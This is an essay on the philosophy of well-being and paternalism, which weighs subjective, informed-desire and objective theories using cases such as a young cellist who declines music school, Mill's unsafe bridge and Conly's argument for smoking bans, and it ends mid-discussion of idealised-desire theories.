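# Whose judgement should settle what is good for a person

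## The question, and three things "settling" it can mean

In philosophy, well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. "Welfare" and "quality of life" mean nearly the same thing. Well-being covers everything that is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else, which might include pleasure, friendship or getting what one wants. In everyday speech, the word is more closely tied to health. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in and about whose opinion should count when two people differ over whether a life is going well. The person living the life is an obvious candidate. Some views give more weight to the opinion of a better-informed version of her, of people with wider experience than hers, or of human beings in general.

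Being good for someone is different from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good and may benefit other people, though it remains an open question whether giving the money is good for the donor. Aristotle thought that virtuous choices are always in the chooser's interest, but even if he was right, being virtuous and being good for the chooser are distinct. *Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) also distinguishes well-being from its causes and from what makes the world better. Winning the lottery is a cause of well-being and not a part of it, because it helps most winners only through what the money buys. And what is good for a person may not make the world better, since perhaps the world would be better if wicked people fared badly.

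People who talk about wasted lives often shift between these ideas. Someone who complains that a gifted woman is wasting her life may mean that she could do more for others, or that her life is less admirable than it might be. Neither complaint is about her well-being, unless the speaker also thinks she herself is losing something.

Mira, an invented example, is nineteen and has played the cello since she was seven. She also plays undemanding tile-matching games on her phone, and she prefers them to serious music. When a music school offers her a place, she turns it down. Her teacher thinks this is a mistake for Mira herself. The choice doesn't affect anyone else's interests. It is hard to say whether Mira has ever got out of the music what her teacher gets out of it.

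### Three senses of "settle"

To "settle" what is good for Mira can mean to make it good for her, to be the best guide to what is good for her, or to have the right to decide what happens.

A verdict is constitutive if it makes something good for a person, and evidential if it only indicates that it is. Votes in an election are constitutive because they make a candidate the winner, so the voters as a body cannot be wrong about who won. An opinion poll is only evidence of who will win, and it can be badly off. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether a given preference is more like a vote or a poll. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines piety as what all the gods love, and Socrates answers that the gods must love pious things because those things are already pious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* applies the same reasoning to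 John Stuart Mill, who ranked any two pleasures by the preferences of people who knew both and could enjoy both. If those people prefer poetry to a children's game because they see a dignity in the life that poetry belongs to, their preference is evidence of a value that existed before the preference did.

Some people think that an autonomous person determines what is good for her through her desires and goals, rather than merely knowing what it is. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls this view the agent-constitution of the good. On this view, if a diabetic autonomously chooses not to take insulin, insulin is not in her interest, and a doctor who thinks otherwise is wrong. Kious finds the view appealing but false. He argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even where it seems to depend only on their own aims. He thinks the view looks true because people have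 private decisions in mind, where the limits on what can be good for someone are easy to miss.

It takes some care even to state a constitutive view. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes a formula from economics: one policy is better for an individual than another if and only if she would choose it, given the chance. That would hold if her choosing made the policy better for her. It would hold just as well if she were an infallible judge of something her choice had no part in making. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, closes the gap with a definition on which a thing is basically good for someone "if and only if, because, and to the extent that" she values it under the proper conditions. The "because" is what makes her valuing constitutive. (Hausman himself rejects the constitutive claim, even for preferences that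 are informed and rational.)

Even if Mira's preference doesn't make the games better for her, it might still be the best sign anybody has of what is good for her. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people don't always aim at their own benefit, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them even when they do. They conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. But they add that if people do seek their own benefit and are good judges of it, their preferences will reliably indicate what is good for them. That is a lot to assume, and Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that this defence of using preferences as evidence is incomplete until someone shows that they are reliable enough. Their reliability presumably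 varies with the choice. Mira knows better than anyone whether she enjoyed last night's game, but she may have very little idea what she would enjoy after four years at a music school.

The best judge of what is good for a person can be someone whose own attitudes do nothing to make it good. Suppose Mira's desires are what make things good for her. Her sister, who has watched her take up and abandon several hobbies, might predict what Mira will want next year more accurately than Mira does, but Mira's desires would still determine what is good for her.

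### The right to decide

Being right about what is good for a person doesn't by itself entitle anyone to act on it. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes a stroke patient, Bob, who will not get enough nutrition to survive unless he has an operation to place a feeding tube. Bob is competent to decide and understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses. His doctor thinks the operation would be good for him. Even if she is right, and knows what is good for Bob better than he does, she is not entitled to operate, though she may keep trying to change his mind.

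Groll's explanation is that Bob's refusal functions as an order. The doctor isn't supposed to weigh it against the benefits of the operation, because an order excludes those benefits from her deliberation. Groll calls a will with this kind of force structurally decisive. He contrasts it with authority about facts. It makes no sense to tell someone, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to say, "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it." Bob can therefore settle what happens to him without settling what is good for him.

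Carl, another patient in Groll's paper, needs the same operation and refuses it just as firmly. But Carl is confused, has no adequate grasp of the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so he cannot issue a binding order. His wishes still matter, because operating on a man who resists can do him more harm than good, and Groll thinks that shaping his own life, as far as he can, may itself be part of Carl's good. Someone deciding for Carl might leave him alone solely because he wants to be left alone. Groll would then call Carl's will substantially decisive, meaning that it counts as one part of his good and outweighs the other parts.

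Groll therefore concludes that a doctor can do what Bob wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect him. If she spares him the operation because she has calculated that getting his own way is best for him, she is treating him as if he were Carl. Mira's teacher would make the same mistake if she dropped the subject of music school only because she had worked out that arguing makes Mira miserable.

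Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates a practical argument against it from an argument based on a right of autonomy. The practical argument is that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. This could be false, and it depends partly on how well the people who interfere can judge. The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on this, because paternalism would violate the right whatever the consequences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* quotes a blunt version from the economist Bernheim, who holds that his views about his life are paramount because it is his life, even if he is a poor judge of his own good.

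Another defence of the patient's refusal starts from what is good for her. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* treats autonomy as valuable for what it makes possible, and argues that forcing an unwanted intervention on a competent adult does psychological damage serious enough to outweigh even saving their life. This is a strong psychological claim, and the argument would not protect a patient for whom it was false, such as someone who would be furious for a week and then glad, whereas Bob's order would still bind his doctor in that case.

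People often conflate the three senses. *Decision-making approaches in transgender healthcare* describes a paternalistic model of medicine based on the assumptions that there are shared, objective criteria for what is best and that a clinician can discern what meets them for a given client. The clinician then decides on the treatment. But someone can accept both assumptions and deny that the clinician should decide, as Bob's doctor must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being makes the general point that a person can consistently hold a highly élitist theory of the good and forbid all paternalism. On some interpretations, Mill came close to this.

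The separation isn't complete, though, because a badly misinformed person may not be making an autonomous decision. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* gives the example of a man considering a vasectomy. He must know that the operation will make him infertile, but he can decide autonomously without knowing the biomechanics of sperm production. So the right to decide requires some knowledge, but not much. Mira has enough if she understands what the school is offering and knows that it may not offer again. She doesn't need to know what it is like to play late Beethoven well.

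### Subjective and objective theories

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being by asking whether things are good for us because we want them, or whether we want them because they are good. Subjective theories make a person's good depend on her favourable attitudes, such as wanting, liking or valuing. On Heathwood's definition, they imply that something is intrinsically good for a person if and only if she has the relevant attitude toward it or it involves such an attitude of hers. (The second clause covers happiness, since someone can be happy about her job without ever having formed an attitude toward her own happiness.) The standard example is the desire theory, on which a person's good is getting what she wants. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) discusses another way to understand the person's own verdict, the theory that well-being consists in her judgement of how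 her life is going overall. To support the subjective approach, Heathwood imagines Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life and dutifully learns a vast amount about insects. The knowledge is no use to him, and he doesn't care about having it and never will. Most subjectivists expect readers to agree that Henry has gained nothing.

Objective theories hold that at least one basic good involves no favourable attitude on the person's part. Knowledge and freedom are typical candidates. Some objectivists just list such goods, while perfectionists explain the list by saying that these things perfect human nature. Thomas Nagel, whom Heathwood quotes, gives a case that supports objective theories. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies every desire he has left. Nagel thinks most people would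 call this a severe misfortune for the man himself, even though the man doesn't mind. Subjectivists can reply, though it is hard to say about someone you love, that a life may lack every kind of excellence and still be good for the person living it.

Choosing between a subjective and an objective theory doesn't settle whether to rely on the person's own judgement or that of experts. A subjectivist still has to choose which of Mira's attitudes count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes the preferences people actually have from those they can form with accurate information and careful thought, and both from those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. With unlimited cognitive abilities, Mira might disagree with her actual self about almost everything, so even a theory based on her own preferences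 could go against her actual judgement. An objectivist has to decide what belongs on the list of things that are good for people, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflective judgement is all anyone can work with here, whichever theory they favour. Mira can reflect too, and the list might even include running one's own life.

Sometimes the same judge fits both kinds of theory. Mill's view is a kind of desire theory if the preferences of his experienced judges make poetry better, but he can be a perfectionist if those preferences only reveal that it is better. The judges and their verdict are the same in both cases. The border between subjective and objective theories is also in dispute, and Wall and Sobel (2025) note in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* that rival ways of drawing it classify theories differently. Classifying a theory as subjective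 or objective therefore does little to identify whose judgement it relies on.

### Four ways of judging Mira's choice

The four views below are about what is good for Mira, and none of them by itself gives anyone the right to send her to the school.

On the own-choice view, what Mira actually chooses or prefers for herself settles what is good for her, so her refusal answers the question. On the informed-self view, her good depends on what she would want for herself if she were fully informed about both lives and made no errors in reasoning, which could vindicate either her or her teacher. On the experienced-judge view, it depends on the preferences of people who know both serious music and undemanding games and can appreciate both, so we would have to work out whether Mira is one of them. On the general-human view, it depends on what is good for human beings as such, or what they would agree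 on, so Mira's liking for the games matters only as far as that standard allows.

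## The view that a person's own choice decides

The own-choice view holds that x is better than y for S if and only if S prefers x to y. Many economists treat preferring x as being disposed to choose it. On that reading, Mira's refusal is enough to show that not going to the music school is better for her, since she could have gone and chose not to. The view is constitutive, meaning that her preference makes not going better for her and is not just good evidence that it is better.

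Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, so he didn't hold this view, though he often appears at the start of the tradition. As Sumner (1992) explains in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Bentham took pleasure to be a kind of sensation that people recognise by how it feels. On that account, Mira knows her own pleasures best, but choosing a thing doesn't make it pleasant. Some of Bentham's successors defined pleasure in terms closer to preference. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, described pleasures as sensations that a person would like to prolong, and Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that someone apprehends as desirable while she is having it. Both definitions concern feelings a person already has, so neither helps with a school that Mira has never attended.

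Welfare economics, which evaluates policies by how well off they make people, began with the same theory. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes how A. C. Pigou, in 1920, still located welfare in states of consciousness but wanted something that a scientist could measure. He proposed using money, assuming that what people will pay reflects what they desire. Pigou treated preferences as evidence of welfare, but later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took the satisfaction of preferences to be welfare itself. John Harsanyi called the result the principle of preference autonomy and wrote that, in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

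The principle fits well with consumer sovereignty, the doctrine that an economy should serve what consumers want rather than what a planner thinks they should want. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita says that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics, and finds it disturbing. Harsanyi himself did not rely on every preference people happen to have. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* reports that by 1997 he was arguing for informed preferences over actual ones. Choices can be observed, a practical advantage that attracted economists, but this is no reason to think that choosing something makes it good.

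### Why her own attitudes should count

Philosophers have better reasons for tying a person's good to her attitudes. The most influential starts from cases like Henry's, who learned about insects out of duty and got nothing from it. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that anything intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with something he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive" if he were rational and aware. He thought the opposite view was "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Connie Rosati, who developed the idea in the 1990s, held that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. This condition is called the resonance requirement. Heathwood suspects that most people who accept it do so because it seems right, and it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

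The resonance requirement is much weaker than the formula. It rules out goods that could never engage Mira, but many things that do engage her might be bad for her. As Railton words it, the requirement also concerns what would attract her if she were rational and aware, so her teacher can accept all of it and still claim that late Beethoven would move Mira if she knew it better.

Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, tries to get closer to the formula by reading the requirement strictly. He holds that something is good for a person only if it would matter to her, as she actually is, if she were considering it. He adds what he calls a No-Rejection requirement, on which whatever does matter to someone is good for her. His example is a young man who is wildly enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but has no idea what the career involves. If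 he could take in the facts, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist, but at present he only gets annoyed when people try to explain. Lemaire thinks that a philosophical career is good for this man and an activist's career isn't, even if philosophy will disappoint him. Otherwise, he argues, we couldn't explain what is wrong with treating the man's enthusiasm as if it counted for nothing.

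But the man's right to choose his own career, whether or not he chooses well, could explain this. Bob, the stroke patient, likewise has the right to refuse an operation that would benefit him. Lemaire acknowledges that his argument has little force against people who don't already lean towards a subjective theory, since they can reply that they are describing well-being and that whether paternalism is legitimate is a separate issue.

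The same difficulty affects a popular argument from respect. Hawkins (2010), in *The subjective intuition*, reports that many philosophers think subjective theories honour a person's own evaluation of her life, and that Sumner adds that they respect her autonomy. It can be arrogant to tell a woman that something she treasures is no good for her, and these philosophers want a theory that avoids doing so. Hawkins thinks this misdescribes why psychology matters to well-being. Hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good for us, is a subjective theory, yet it often conflicts with people's own evaluations. If I prefer a more painful life with full knowledge of what it is like, a hedonist thinks I am wrong about which life is better for me.

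Hawkins also thinks that a person's evaluations can be too damaged to defer to. She describes Savita, who grew up believing that it is good for a woman to be subservient. Savita's husband is unkind and works her hard, and she is always hungry because the men and boys eat first. She might rate this life far more highly than it deserves, and because her values shape how she ranks any alternative, learning about more equal societies might not change her mind. Hawkins proposes that any life spent above a certain threshold of mood and self-worth is better for Savita than any life spent below it, whatever Savita thinks. Among the lives above the threshold, her informed values determine which is best. One could reject the details, including the idea of a sharp threshold, and still accept that respecting Savita's opinion doesn't make it true.

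The formula is also attractive because it is neutral between ways of life. A monk and a stockbroker can both be doing well if each has the life he prefers, and nobody has to decide whether contemplation is better than money. Heathwood points out that a desire theorist can still explain why knowledge and friendship look like universal goods, since nearly everyone wants them. He finds it at least as plausible that friendship would do nothing for a strange person who truly had no interest in it as that it would benefit her anyway. A drawback of this neutrality is that it extends to everyone. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares, and if that is what he most prefers, the formula implies that nothing would be better for him. Heathwood notes that a desire theorist can accept this and still criticise such desires on moral or aesthetic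 grounds.

### Choosing by mistake

The most familiar objection to the formula is that people sometimes choose on the basis of false beliefs. Heathwood imagines a man who craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He prefers eating the pie to leaving it, so the formula implies that eating it is better for him.

Many desire theorists try to avoid such objections by counting only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing gains nothing from the snow if she has to cancel the trip. The restriction doesn't solve the pie case, because the man wants the pie for its own sake. Heathwood also doubts the restriction, because a father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only as a means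 to something else.

Heathwood replies to the pie case that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him overall. He gets something he very much wants, but for days afterwards his desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike are frustrated. Desire theorists who accept this reply assess a life by adding up the desires satisfied in it, weighted by strength, and subtracting those frustrated. They don't need to imagine a better-informed version of the man or predict that such a person would lose all interest in pie.

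Eden Lin argues for a similar conclusion in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). He proposes assessing each possible course of events by the attitudes the person would actually have in it, however ill-informed she might be. If the man eats the pie, he will be ill and hate it. If Mira goes to the music school, we assess that course by how she would feel about the music while she was there. This explains most of what is wrong with mistaken choices, and it keeps a person's good connected to attitudes that are really hers.

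It also takes the decision away from the person choosing. The man at the table has chosen, but his choice turns out to be worse for him because of attitudes he will have tomorrow. Nor does anyone in these theories add up his desires for him; the total is a fact he may never know. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* similarly argues that most desire theories don't let individuals decide what makes their lives go well. Only desire theories based on a person's global desires, meaning her desires about her life as a whole, leave that to her.

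### Choosing for someone else's sake

People also choose what they know to be worse for them. Robert Adams, quoted in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), observes that someone may clear-headedly sacrifice her own good for another person or an ideal. She may, for example, tell the truth because she loves truthfulness, even when doing so harms her greatly and benefits nobody. More information would not change her mind, because she isn't making a mistake.

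Amartya Sen made the distinction between sympathy and commitment familiar to economists in *Rational Fools* (1977). If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, and you act to stop it, Sen calls your motive sympathy, and your own welfare is involved. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are prepared to do something about it, your motive is commitment. Commitment breaks the link between choice and welfare, because a person acting from it can choose an option she expects to leave her worse off than another available option.

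Adding up a person's desires over a lifetime explains some of these cases. Heathwood imagines a person who diverts a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto himself. He gets what he most prefers but loses the chance to satisfy any later desires, so a desire theorist can agree that the choice was terrible for him. A smaller sacrifice is harder to explain. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you tell a white lie and let her have it. You crave it all evening but still prefer that she had it. You will satisfy just as many later desires as you would have otherwise. You seem to have acted against your own interest, even though you did what you most wanted to do and never stopped wanting to have done it.

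Adding up satisfied desires also causes trouble. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake up every morning with an intense desire for another dose. She has a lifetime's supply, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. Her total of satisfied desires rises every day, yet it is hard to believe that the injection has made her better off. Parfit suggested going by her preferences about her life as a whole, since she may well prefer a life without the addiction. But the person at the trolley switch also preferred, as a whole, the life that he cut short.

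Sidgwick's solution was to count only what a person desires for himself. Heathwood argues that this excludes too much. If you deeply want your team to win, its winning is good for you, even though the desire isn't about you. His own solution separates two senses of "want". In one sense, you want whatever you voluntarily do. In the other, you want what attracts you, and you can do something without wanting to do it at all. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling visits him with a sinking heart. He chose the visit, but the walk was what appealed to him. For Heathwood, only attraction matters to well-being, so giving away the pizza was a sacrifice. If the thought of your friend enjoying it delighted you, or you would have felt too guilty to enjoy it yourself, giving it away might have been better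 for you.

This seems right about the pizza, and it fits the resonance requirement, since Railton wrote of what a person finds compelling or attractive. But it is a poor defence of the own-choice view, because it allows that a person's deliberate and well-informed choice can be wrong about her good. The formula also leaves out differences that a ranking can't express. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes two violinists at a party who both prefer that the guests listen. One is a beginner who expects to be ignored and would be thrilled to have an audience. The other takes an audience for granted and would be miserable without one. Their preference is the same, but being heard would greatly benefit the beginner, while being ignored would greatly harm the other. Pallies thinks the difference lies in what each is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in.

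Altruistic preferences create a further difficulty when a government tries to add up everybody's good. If a child's health counts once for the child, and again for each parent and grandparent who wants the child to be healthy, a child with a large and loving family gets extra weight. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* raises this objection to Harsanyi, and concludes that his reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him to go further and use happiness as the measure of a person's good.

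A person may still have a claim to have her altruistic choices honoured. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* proposes an "autonomy principle", under which an informed person decides where the moral weight due to her should go. Suppose a mother asks that help meant for her go to her daughter. Insisting on helping the mother instead would be a peculiar way to take her seriously, even though she would lose out if her request were granted. Her choice settles what others should do with her share, but not what would have been best for her.

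### Framing, and opportunity in place of welfare

Some choices depend on how the options are described. A patient might choose surgery when her doctor says that ninety in a hundred people survive the operation, but radiotherapy when her doctor says that ten in a hundred die from the operation, even though the treatments and the odds are the same. Psychologists have produced such reversals in experiments. They are a worse problem for the formula than mistakes or sacrifices because they lead it to a contradiction. If S prefers x to y under one description and y to x under another, the formula implies both that x is better for her than y and that y is better for her than x.

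A defender could say that what is good for the patient depends on the description, so that surgery is better for her as long as her doctor talks about survival. But then the doctor could change which treatment was better for her by changing a sentence. The defender could instead count only the choice made under the fairest description, but someone has to judge which description that is, and the patient's choices can't settle it because they change with the description. It may help to ask what she would choose after hearing both descriptions. If she has a settled answer, it is a good candidate for her real preference, but if she doesn't, her choice can't decide which treatment is better for her.

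The economist Robert Sugden suspects that people normally lack coherent preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he writes that the failures of rational choice theory are systemic rather than isolated, and that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences. He still wants to keep consumer sovereignty. His opportunity criterion, introduced in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), assesses an economy by the range of options it gives each person, regardless of which she prefers. He models an exchange economy in which rational traders seek profits and consumers need not be consistent at all. Richard Godden, reviewing Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, identifies the underlying idea that more opportunity is better than less from each citizen's own point of view. Sugden regards people as responsible for what they do with their options, and he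 doesn't try to judge whether they chose well.

On this approach the patient should have access to both treatments, and the economist has no opinion about which is better for her. That avoids the contradiction, but the criterion no longer answers the question the formula was meant to answer. It also still partly relies on a claim about people's interests, namely that having more options is good for them. A gambler who asks a casino to bar him wants fewer options, and he may have good reason to. *Taking psychology seriously*, which approaches Sugden's book from a psychological theory of motivation, calls the criterion a step in the right direction but says it doesn't take insights from psychology seriously enough. Whether or not more options are always in someone's interest, there is a case for letting her choose among the options she has. John Stuart Mill made that case without supposing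 that her choice makes anything good.

### Mill on why she should decide

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a competent adult in order to prevent harm to others, but not for her own good. Conduct that directly affects only herself, or others with their consent, is her own business. Other people may still argue or plead with her, think less of her and keep away from her. The principle doesn't cover children or people too deluded to understand what they are doing. Mill also excluded whole societies that he considered barbarian, an exclusion that few of his admirers would now defend.

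Mill argued that a person cares more than anyone else about her own well-being and that, however ordinary she is, she is far better placed than anyone else to know her own feelings and circumstances. When the public interferes in someone's private conduct, he thought, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, her way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, and she should follow it even if it isn't "the best in itself".

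Mill's best-known exception concerns a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill denied that this really infringes the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, Mill thought the official should warn him and let him decide whether to risk it. Someone who already knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross for the thrill is in the same position as a man who has been warned.

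The bridge case depends on a single fact the man doesn't know and on an aim he obviously has. Mira doesn't know what four years at a music school would be like, but that isn't enough to justify sending her there. Her teacher has plenty of time to tell her about it, and can't know that she would be glad she went. If ordinary ignorance about the future were enough, almost every important decision would be open to interference.

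Mill's ban on compelling competent adults can seem to clash with his ranking of pleasures by the preferences of experienced judges. As with Bob's doctor, knowing what is better for someone doesn't bring authority over her, but Mill's utilitarianism makes the two positions harder to reconcile. If actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, it ought sometimes to be right to force a person towards a better pleasure, and Mill's ban seems never to allow this.

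*Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* (Riley, 2024) discusses Piers Norris Turner's answer, that Mill's ban rests on competence. On Turner's reading, authority in any area should go to whoever is most likely to judge well, and for a person's own affairs that is always the person herself. She will sometimes be wrong, but it would be irrational to replace a better judge with a worse one in advance. Riley objects that Mill didn't believe the person is always the better judge. Mill wrote freely about the folly and depraved tastes of ordinary people, and Turner himself concedes that it should have been clear to Mill that they aren't always the best judges of their own good.

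Riley answers that Mill was an unusual kind of utilitarian. On Riley's reading, Mill used "the general happiness" to mean the happiness of each person taken separately, not a grand total, and he counted the liberty of choosing as part of the outcome, along with whatever followed from the choice. Riley then uses the ranking of pleasures to defend the ban, arguing that the feeling of security and justice that comes with equal rights is a pleasure of such high quality that no amount of any conflicting kind can outweigh it. The experts' ranking therefore supports leaving people alone, even when they choose badly by the experts' standards.

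This makes Mill consistent, but only if one pleasure is infinitely better than others. A reader who doubts that any pleasure is will be left with a strong presumption against compulsion but no absolute ban. Mill's ranking of pleasures also supports that presumption in a simpler way. Experienced judges prefer serious music because of what it is like to enjoy it, and if her teacher forced Mira to practise for four years, she might learn to play beautifully but never enjoy it.

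### The case for coercion

Sarah Conly thinks the presumption is much too strong. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she draws on psychological research to argue that people are persistently bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that warnings and education often don't help. Most smokers want long and healthy lives. If a ban on cigarettes would get them what they want and do more good than harm, Conly thinks the government should impose one. She doesn't claim to know better than other people what they should live for. She extends Mill's reasoning about the bridge to people who have read the warning sign and cross anyway, because she thinks the sign makes little difference to many of them.

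In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) offers a way to assess that extension by contrasting two cases. In the first, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's will because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. In the second, Mr R., who is competent but has just been paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, having imagined just such an accident, he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life with his family. An intern who wants to refuse his request is appealing to Mr R.'s own values, and Ben-Moshe thinks this makes her paternalism easier to justify than the other doctor's. He considers the objection that a patient may resent obeying a truer or better version of himself as much as obeying a stranger. He replies that it matters whether Mr R. could come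 to accept that other self's authority by deliberating from where he is now.

A smoker who has tried to quit six times could probably accept Conly's ban in that way. But another smoker may understand the risks and prefer forty years with cigarettes to fifty without. The ban applies to her too, and it is not a means to her own ends. Even a smoker who wants to quit can be worse off under it. Heathwood describes one who resists his cravings for a wretched month and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He would have been better off smoking. Conly can answer that such people are few and that the ban saves many more years of life than it spoils. That may be true, but it justifies the contented smoker's loss by other people's gains, so Conly can no longer claim that the ban is for that smoker's own good.

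Critics can also object that the biases Conly describes affect legislators too, and that tobacco companies lobby them. This is a good reason for caution but not a decisive one, because a committee that reads the evidence on smoking over several months doesn't have to decide during a craving.

Bob's case raises a deeper objection. If a competent person's refusal works like an order, showing that she reasons badly doesn't cancel it, unless she reasons so badly that she isn't competent. Conly replies that we respect people by helping them get what they want, and that our reverence for autonomy rests on overestimating how well people think. This may be persuasive about cigarettes, since the law can restrict what shops sell without anyone touching a smoker, but it is much less persuasive about Bob, whose doctor would have to operate on him while he was telling her to stop.

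## The view that her better-informed self decides

Conly argues for bans on the assumption that people often choose badly by their own standards, so she needs a way to identify those standards that doesn't rely on what people choose. The informed-self view provides one, which is to ask what a person would want for herself if she had full information and made no errors of reasoning. The view is still constitutive, because the person's attitudes make things good for her, but these are the attitudes she would have under better conditions. Philosophers call this move from actual to improved attitudes idealisation.

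Idealisation can remove desires. The man who craves cherry pie would presumably lose interest in it if he knew about his allergy. Idealisation can also add desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it if he tried it. It is hard to believe that pineapple cannot benefit him until he learns about it.

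Sobel also explains why someone who ties a person's good to her desires might prefer the informed ones. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She has a real desire, but it is for the marriage as she imagines it, and that marriage isn't available. A desire formed with an accurate understanding of the marriage would be a response to the marriage itself. People recognise the difference when they say, after getting something, that they never really wanted it. (David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks desires make things good has a reason to correct them.)

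The view keeps much of the own-choice view's appeal. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in her, partly because this helps explain why people normally take an interest in their own good. Someone who thinks a person's good is independent of her motives can say that she has a separate desire to pursue it, whatever it turns out to be. But Loeb asks why she would have that desire if her good might be unrelated to anything else that moves her.

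### From a perfect forecast to an advisor

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of the theory in 1874. On this version, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual", so Mira would have to know that she would practise for five hours a day at the music school and also grasp what the fifth hour would feel like in February. Because the definition refers to what she would desire now, the forecast improves her knowledge, but the desire is still that of a nineteen-year-old.

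John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that a person's good is set by the plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. He called this reflection deliberative rationality. Rawls accepted that if a man's rational plan centres on counting blades of grass, counting them is good for him.

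In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this procedure. Suppose Mira dislikes practice rooms because a teacher shouted at her in one when she was nine. If she thought often enough about the fact that nobody at the new school shouts, the dislike might wear off, and Brandt would then call it irrational.

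*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Brandt can't separate desires that would actually fade from desires that would only conceivably fade, since both claims concern an imaginary course of treatment. This doesn't seem to follow, because claims about imaginary situations can be true or false. A steel mug could conceivably shatter if someone dropped it, but it wouldn't. Brandt's limit on information is a more serious problem. As Murphy (1999) points out, Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, whereas Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. A smoker in 1900 could have thought about every established fact and still wanted to smoke, and it would be odd to conclude that cigarettes were good for her until their harms were established.

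Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person happens to have from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition is needed because someone who has all the facts can still be upset. Mira, for example, might know everything about the school and still refuse because she had quarrelled with her teacher that morning.

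Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how quickly such conditions become demanding. To choose well between two films, you need to know about both and be able to understand what you know. You also need to know what effect each would have on you, and Shemmer thinks only someone who has experienced them could know that. If we ask the same for whole lives, the person whose desires count must have experienced every life open to you. Shemmer then describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics, enjoys proving difficult theorems and wants to get back to them. That desire has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

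Sometimes the informed self lacks a desire because she is informed. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows when it starts, so she has no desire to look it up.

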